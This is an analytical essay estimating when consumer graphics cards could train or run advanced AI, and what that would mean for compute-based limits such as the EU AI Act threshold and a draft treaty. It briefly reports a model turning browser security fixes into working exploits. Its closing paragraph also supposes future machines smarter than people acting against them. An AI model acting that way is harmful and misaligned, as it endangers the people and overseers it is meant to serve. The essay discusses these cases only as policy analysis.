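Quiz questions make lookup seem easier than it is, because anyone answering one already knows what to look up. A mechanic who hears a strange noise thinks of a worn bearing because she already knows what one sounds like. A beginner who hears the same noise may not know what to look up, even with the complete manual.

The problem is worse for new ideas, which often come from putting together two facts that nobody had connected. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and checking them all at a thousandth of a second each would take 16 years. A network that has learned the facts may connect two of them without this search. Reasoning for longer doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. Li tested 30 models with and without extended reasoning, and found that it raised scores by 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure questions.

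But people don't have all their knowledge ready either, since most memories stay idle until something cues them. An expert may need to remember only the outline of a field and enough about each part to know when to look further. Nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

Even if all 1e11 bits had to be in the network, a gaming computer might be able to run it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts network with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time. With 8-bit parameters, such a mixture-of-experts network would take up 65 gigabytes and read about 6 gigabytes for each token. A gaming computer can have 128 gigabytes of main memory, and if it read that memory at 60 gigabytes a second, it could produce about ten tokens a second. At the higher estimate of 100 gigabytes of knowledge, the network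 would take up 520 gigabytes and wouldn't fit in that memory.

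## How long the fall to cheap hardware could take

A gaming computer may have enough memory to hold a person's knowledge, but somebody still has to train the system that uses that knowledge. The largest training runs of 2026 take about a million times as much computation as one gaming card can do in a year. Better methods and faster cards are narrowing that gap, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long it could take to close.

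### What one card can do in a year

An RTX 4090 does 8.3e13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Training programs typically reach about 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, so in one card-year it does

8.3e13 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 1e21 FLOP.

A human lifetime of learning, at 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP, therefore takes 100 to 1,000 card-years. Running an adult brain's computation at human speed takes only 3 to 30 cards, with the same 40 percent allowance. So the brain is more direct evidence that a cheap machine could run a mind than that it could train one. Training the mind on those few cards would take as long as a childhood, and finishing in a year would take about 30 times as many cards.

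That many cards is still not a huge expense, although nobody can buy a learning method as good as a child's to run on them. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 at $1,599, and running one all year uses about $400 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hundred cards would cost about $200,000 for the year and a thousand about $2 million, not counting the computers they are installed in.

Lower precision shortens the time a lot:

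| Card and number format | FLOP in a year at 40% of peak | Years for one human lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 1.0e21 | 100 to 1,000 |
| RTX 4090, 16-bit | 2.1e21 | 50 to 500 |
| RTX 5090, 16-bit | 2.6e21 | 40 to 400 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 2.1e22 | 5 to 50 |

The last row is optimistic because training makes many tiny adjustments that 4-bit numbers can round away. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers but kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Synapses seem to store only about 5 bits each, though, so a fair comparison with the brain probably doesn't require 32-bit arithmetic.

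Memory also limits what one card can train in a year. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the planned adjustments along with the parameters. The RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes would therefore hold a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. The card could train that model on about 110 billion tokens in a year.

### From 1e27 FLOP to one card-year

Suppose the starting point is a run of 1e27 FLOP, slightly above the figure for GPT-6 Astra and more than ten times that for most of the year's Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses 3e26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

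If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

years = ln(starting FLOP ÷ target FLOP) ÷ ln r.

The slowest rate in the table, 1.3-fold a year, is about what small networks gained from better methods between 2012 and 2023. The middle rate comes from the 2024 study of language models, and the tenfold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's review.

| Yearly fall in compute | 1e27 to 1e24 | 1e27 to 1e23 | 1e27 to 1e21 (one card-year) | 1e26 to 1e21 |
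|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 years | 35 years | 53 years | 44 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 8 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |

By about 2032, 2039 or 2079, depending on the rate assumed, one card could therefore repeat a 2026 frontier training run in a year. The assumed rate affects the date far more than the starting point does.

These dates are for matching a model that already exists, which may be enough for someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is already dangerous. No machine as inventive as von Neumann exists yet, and the first one may take more compute to train than today's largest models. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so the largest run of 2028 could take 2.5e28 FLOP. Removing that extra factor of 25 would take 1.4 years at the fastest rate and 12 at the slowest, on top of the two-year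 wait for the run itself.

The columns for 1e23 and 1e24 cover the case where methods never get better than human learning. An RTX 4090 could then never finish the run in a year, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from hardware.

### Cheaper hardware

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. It has recently risen faster for data-center chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

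The RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, is 27 percent faster at 32-bit arithmetic than the RTX 4090 from 2022, but its launch price of $1,999 was 25 percent higher, so a dollar bought almost the same speed. The newer card also has more memory and very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which long-run price charts can miss. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), for example, uses 32-bit speeds, though AI training usually runs at lower precision.

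Suppose gaming cards return to the older trend and double in speed per dollar every 2.46 years. The next table shows how long it would take before one card at the RTX 4090's price could finish the training in a year, starting from 1e27 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute | No floor | Floor at 1e23 FLOP | Floor at 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 10 years | 16 years | 25 years |
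| 10-fold | 5 years | 16 years | 25 years |

Faster hardware shortens the slowest case from 53 years to 25 but barely changes the fastest. If the compute needed can't fall below 1e23, it makes no difference whether it falls threefold or tenfold a year, because better methods reach that floor within a decade and the rest of the wait is for cards that are 100 times faster. At the recent pace of data-center chips, getting those cards would take about 12 years instead of 16. Present chip technology seems to have room for even a thousandfold gain, but only with low-precision numbers.

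### If progress slows down or speeds up

The fall would probably slow as it nears the floor, because reductions usually get harder to find as fewer remain. Suppose each year's reduction is proportional to the distance left, with both measured in orders of magnitude. A fall that starts at tenfold a year, with six orders of magnitude to go, would come within a factor of ten of the floor after 11 years, compared with 5 at a steady rate. Coming within a factor of two would take 18 years.

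Forethought's model of AI-run research also includes a slowdown. Each doubling of efficiency reduces the return on further research by a fixed amount, until the return reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought acknowledges that this rule could overstate or understate the slowdown.

But in the same model, progress initially becomes about eight times faster when AI takes over all the research. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would then produce at least three years of overall AI progress in one year. It counts that as six years of software progress. If the compute needed fell tenfold with each of those years, that would cover the whole fall from 1e27 to 1e21. This comparison is rough because the model tracks how capable AI becomes, and the compute needed for a fixed capability may fall by less.

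Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability show no such jump. Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so better methods may not explain the faster fall. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects AI to speed up progress as it takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

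### The cost of finding better methods

The tables count only the final training run, not the research needed to discover each improvement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of peak speed, $9 billion buys about 4e27 FLOP, or 4 million card-years.

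Much of this money pays for testing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that companies want to be sure of a method before committing to a long, expensive training run. Small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have seemed a waste of time on GPT-2, yet it became very important for larger models.

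It is uncertain how much a shortage of compute slows research. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a group with a thousandth of the compute would still move at about a fifth of the speed (0.6³ = 0.22). This estimate extrapolates far from informal interview answers, and it can't hold for a lone hobbyist who needs a year for each full-scale attempt.

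Adding more researchers won't necessarily speed up the search in proportion, even if they are AI systems. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could hold back millions of virtual researchers.

### Whether the methods become public

A hobbyist can skip all of this research if someone publishes the result, but the largest companies publish their results less and less often. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

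Secrecy delays outsiders longer when their own progress is slower. Nesov guesses that methods available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5.0, cut the compute needed about threefold. If outsiders had to find an equal saving themselves, it would take them about six months if efficiency improved tenfold a year, a year at threefold and more than four years at 1.3-fold. Secrets also get out when researchers change employers, and rivals often find the same idea independently.

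The slowest rate may apply to hobbyists if companies keep their best methods secret and publish only those that need huge training runs. But Chinese companies have published detailed accounts of how they trained strong models, and as long as they continue, the public rate should stay fairly close to the rate inside the leading labs.

### Longer reasoning in place of a larger model

A developer can also save training compute by making a smaller model think for longer. Anthropic scored several OpenAI models on its own index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results next to the models' pretraining losses:

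| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining, but both reasoning models scored higher. The first three models predict text almost equally well, so nearly all of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 must come from later training and longer reasoning. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic did not test all the models with the same settings. Ho also sees some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, in which case GPT-4.5's training contributed to o3's score.

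Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach the same scores on science and mathematics tests. This saving equals one year of decline at the fastest rate in the tables, two at the middle rate and nine at the slowest. Some of the measured yearly fall already includes it, so subtracting those years from every row would be wrong.

The saving requires more computation each time the model runs. For example, a model with 27 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs 2.7e15 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. An RTX 4090 could do that many operations in under a minute and a half, but memory speed limits it to 75 tokens a second with a model of that size, so the answer takes 11 minutes. The card could still answer about 47,000 such questions a year, which is plenty for one patient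 user but far too few for an attack that needs a million quick decisions.

The trade gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a large model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and a model a tenth of its size does so 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that one wrong step ruins an attempt and that the user can recognize a success.

| Steps in the task | Attempts needed, large model | Attempts needed, small model | Small model's total arithmetic compared with the large model's |
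|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.8 | About a quarter |
| 100 | 2.7 | 170 | About 6 times as much |
| 200 | 7.5 | 28,500 | About 380 times as much |

A small model that can notice and repair its mistakes would do much better than this, and reasoning models do some of that. Still, the pattern fits the weak scores of small models on long software tasks. Extra thinking also can't supply missing facts. So for short problems with checkable answers, a hobbyist could use long reasoning to make up for a small training run, but a project lasting several weeks would probably still need a better-trained model.

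## What different minimums mean for limits on computing power

Governments can count chips more easily than they can predict what a model will be able to do, so some rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 1e25 FLOP (Puri, *Small models, big threats*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, which would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 1e22. Anyone with a cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors.

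Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 2e23 FLOP. If training a dangerous system will always take far more than that, limits on computing power could work for as long as governments enforce them, but if it takes less, the limits could fail within years.

### What a limit on training assumes

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, says a training limit works only if dangerous models require clusters large enough for inspectors to watch and any model trained below the limit is harmless. Better methods undermine both conditions. Once someone can train a dangerous model below the limit, governments have to lower the limit. Eventually a cluster too small to watch may be enough, and if a single consumer graphics card is enough, Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible.

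Barnett classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Once a method is published, nobody can take it back. Because nobody knows which improvement will make limits on computing power unworkable, Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips before they are sure they need to. Waiting also makes the job harder, because the world's stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed for a dangerous model also fell threefold a year, the number of such models those chips could train would grow about sevenfold a year.

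Limits on computing power might slow the search for better methods, but probably not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took 4e19 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could perform in about a week.

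These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. Experiments are also growing, and if the trend continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. A cap near that number might slow progress. Sanderson and colleagues likewise conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable.

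### If training always takes a data center

Suppose no method can ever train a dangerous system with less than 1e26 FLOP. A cluster at the draft treaty's limit would then need about 500 years to train one. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centers, and governments could track new high-end chips because a few factories make nearly all of them. Few organizations could afford that much computing anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and will cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

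The rule could also last for decades if the true minimum is low but nobody finds the methods to approach it, or if the companies that find them keep them secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some support for this. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more training compute, and finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it covers. Differences between developers were much larger, with some needing up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If secrecy explains most of that gap, outsiders may catch up slowly. But an inefficient developer could also greatly reduce its compute use by copying what others already do.

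The case for decades of control depends on the compute that outsiders need either falling slowly or having a high minimum. At the slowest rate in the timetable, 1.3-fold a year, the compute needed for a run would take about 32 years to fall from 1e27 FLOP to what 16 H100s can do in one year. At threefold a year it would take eight years, and at tenfold less than four.

### If a small cluster is enough

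Governments can lower their limits as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately change a threshold in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

This works best if progress is slow and steady. Suppose 16 H100s become just enough to train a dangerous model in a year. The table shows how long it would then take for a single chip to be enough if hardware didn't improve.

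| Yearly fall in compute | One H100 is enough after | One RTX 4090 at 16 bits is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 11 years | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2 years |

A sudden discovery would leave much less time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Another reduction of that size would require lowering the limit from 16 chips to two.

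Cheaper hardware brings more people under the draft treaty's limit. Faster chips don't weaken the limit itself, because the treaty measures a cluster by its speed. But if speed per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $30,000 in 2035. Many small businesses could own one, and governments would have to inspect them all.

Limits this low would also restrict a lot of harmless work. Puri estimated that simulated campaigns of fraud, disinformation and other digital abuse took less compute than every ordinary use in the comparison, including predicting protein structures and transcribing calls. The simulated harms fall well short of a catastrophe, and a dangerous general AI might need much more compute. But if it didn't, a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary research.

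Nuclear controls had an advantage over limits on computing power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* calls nuclear controls costly but somewhat enforceable, because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

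### If one consumer device is enough

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. If they are right and a dangerous model could be trained on home computers, a rule based on training compute could not prevent it. Rules based on legal liability, or on companies reporting their safety tests, don't need inspectors to see every training run, but they offer much less assurance.

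Limits on large clusters could still restrict what people do at scale. Puri accepts that these limits would help against drone swarms and mass surveillance, which become more dangerous with more compute. They would do little to stop someone who needs an AI only to design one pathogen.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make this distinction mathematical. Suppose two developers start with the same compute, C. Better chips and methods multiply the smaller developer's effective compute by a each year. The larger one also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a bigger factor, b. If P is the performance that a given amount of compute buys, the gap after t years is

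gap = P(C × bᵗ) − P(C × aᵗ).

The performance gap between the two developers shrinks to zero if performance has a maximum, because both approach it, but the gap can last forever if there is no maximum.

For example, suppose the larger developer's model always makes a tenth as many errors as the smaller one's. If their error rates are 0.1 and 1 percent per step, the models complete a 20-step task 98 and 82 percent of the time. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, both models succeed more than 99.7 percent of the time. But the larger developer's model can still complete tasks ten times as long as the smaller developer's model can, if each has to succeed half the time.

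A limit on computing power therefore only delays a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, but it can preserve a lead that depends on outperforming a rival. The delay may still be long. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap can widen for a while before it closes.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain

All three cases concern training. Limiting training does almost nothing to contain a finished model, because running one takes so little hardware. The draft treaty would let people keep clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory without inspection, which is enough to hold the parameters of the leading open models, at about 1,000 gigabytes.

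Deleting the model wouldn't be enough because, as Barnett points out, ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to check what chips are running as well as what they are training. If someone published the model, governments would have to check every cluster large enough to run it.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban anyone from training these models further with more than 1e23 FLOP, but it wouldn't try to recall them.

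### The claim that the hardware is already too widespread

Some people think the chance to control the hardware has already passed. The advocate who gave 75 percent odds that one RTX 4090 could run an AI as inventive as von Neumann made this argument in 2023. About 130,000 of the cards had reportedly been sold by then, mostly to people with gaming computers. If the advocate is right about the card, anyone who obtained the software could run such an AI on one, and little short of totalitarian surveillance could stop them.

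Byrnes guesses that one card could also train such a system. If so, control would be even harder. But the advocate doubts that it matters much how much compute training takes. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train the system, its parameters would leak sooner or later, and other people could modify them with far less compute.

This view also weakens a common argument for developing general AI soon, which is that the world will later have more chips that could run it. Developing it sooner would help little if people already have enough suitable chips in their homes.

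The claim depends on the low estimate of the brain's computing power, about 1e14 FLOP/s, and on a person's knowledge fitting in a gaming computer's memory. If a machine had to store every synapse separately, no hobbyist would own enough memory. Even if the low estimate is right, someone still has to develop the software, and limits on training could delay the first such system if finding the right method takes large experiments.

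### Using the delay to prepare

Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and asks what people can do before they do. The largest developers usually reach an ability before anyone else, which gives the world a warning period before access is widespread. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to make vaccines quickly, and help power and water companies improve their computer security. Toner supports short delays in releasing models and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, because both lengthen the buffer.

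The buffer may be short. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at four months for general capability, and its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on tests with public ones, so public scores may make open models look closer than they are. These lags are long enough to repair many software flaws, but probably not to rebuild a country's water systems or its capacity to make vaccines.

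Publishing a security fix can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Scher and colleagues don't think defenses will be enough. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, and even in computer security, attackers could have better tools than defenders for a while. Toner's plan therefore depends on whether people can build defenses faster than dangerous abilities spread, and nobody has measured that for biology. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

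Toner's argument also covers only people who misuse AI. Societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines that are smarter than people and act against them. Such machines are the main danger the draft treaty addresses, and it is meant to keep even one from being trained.
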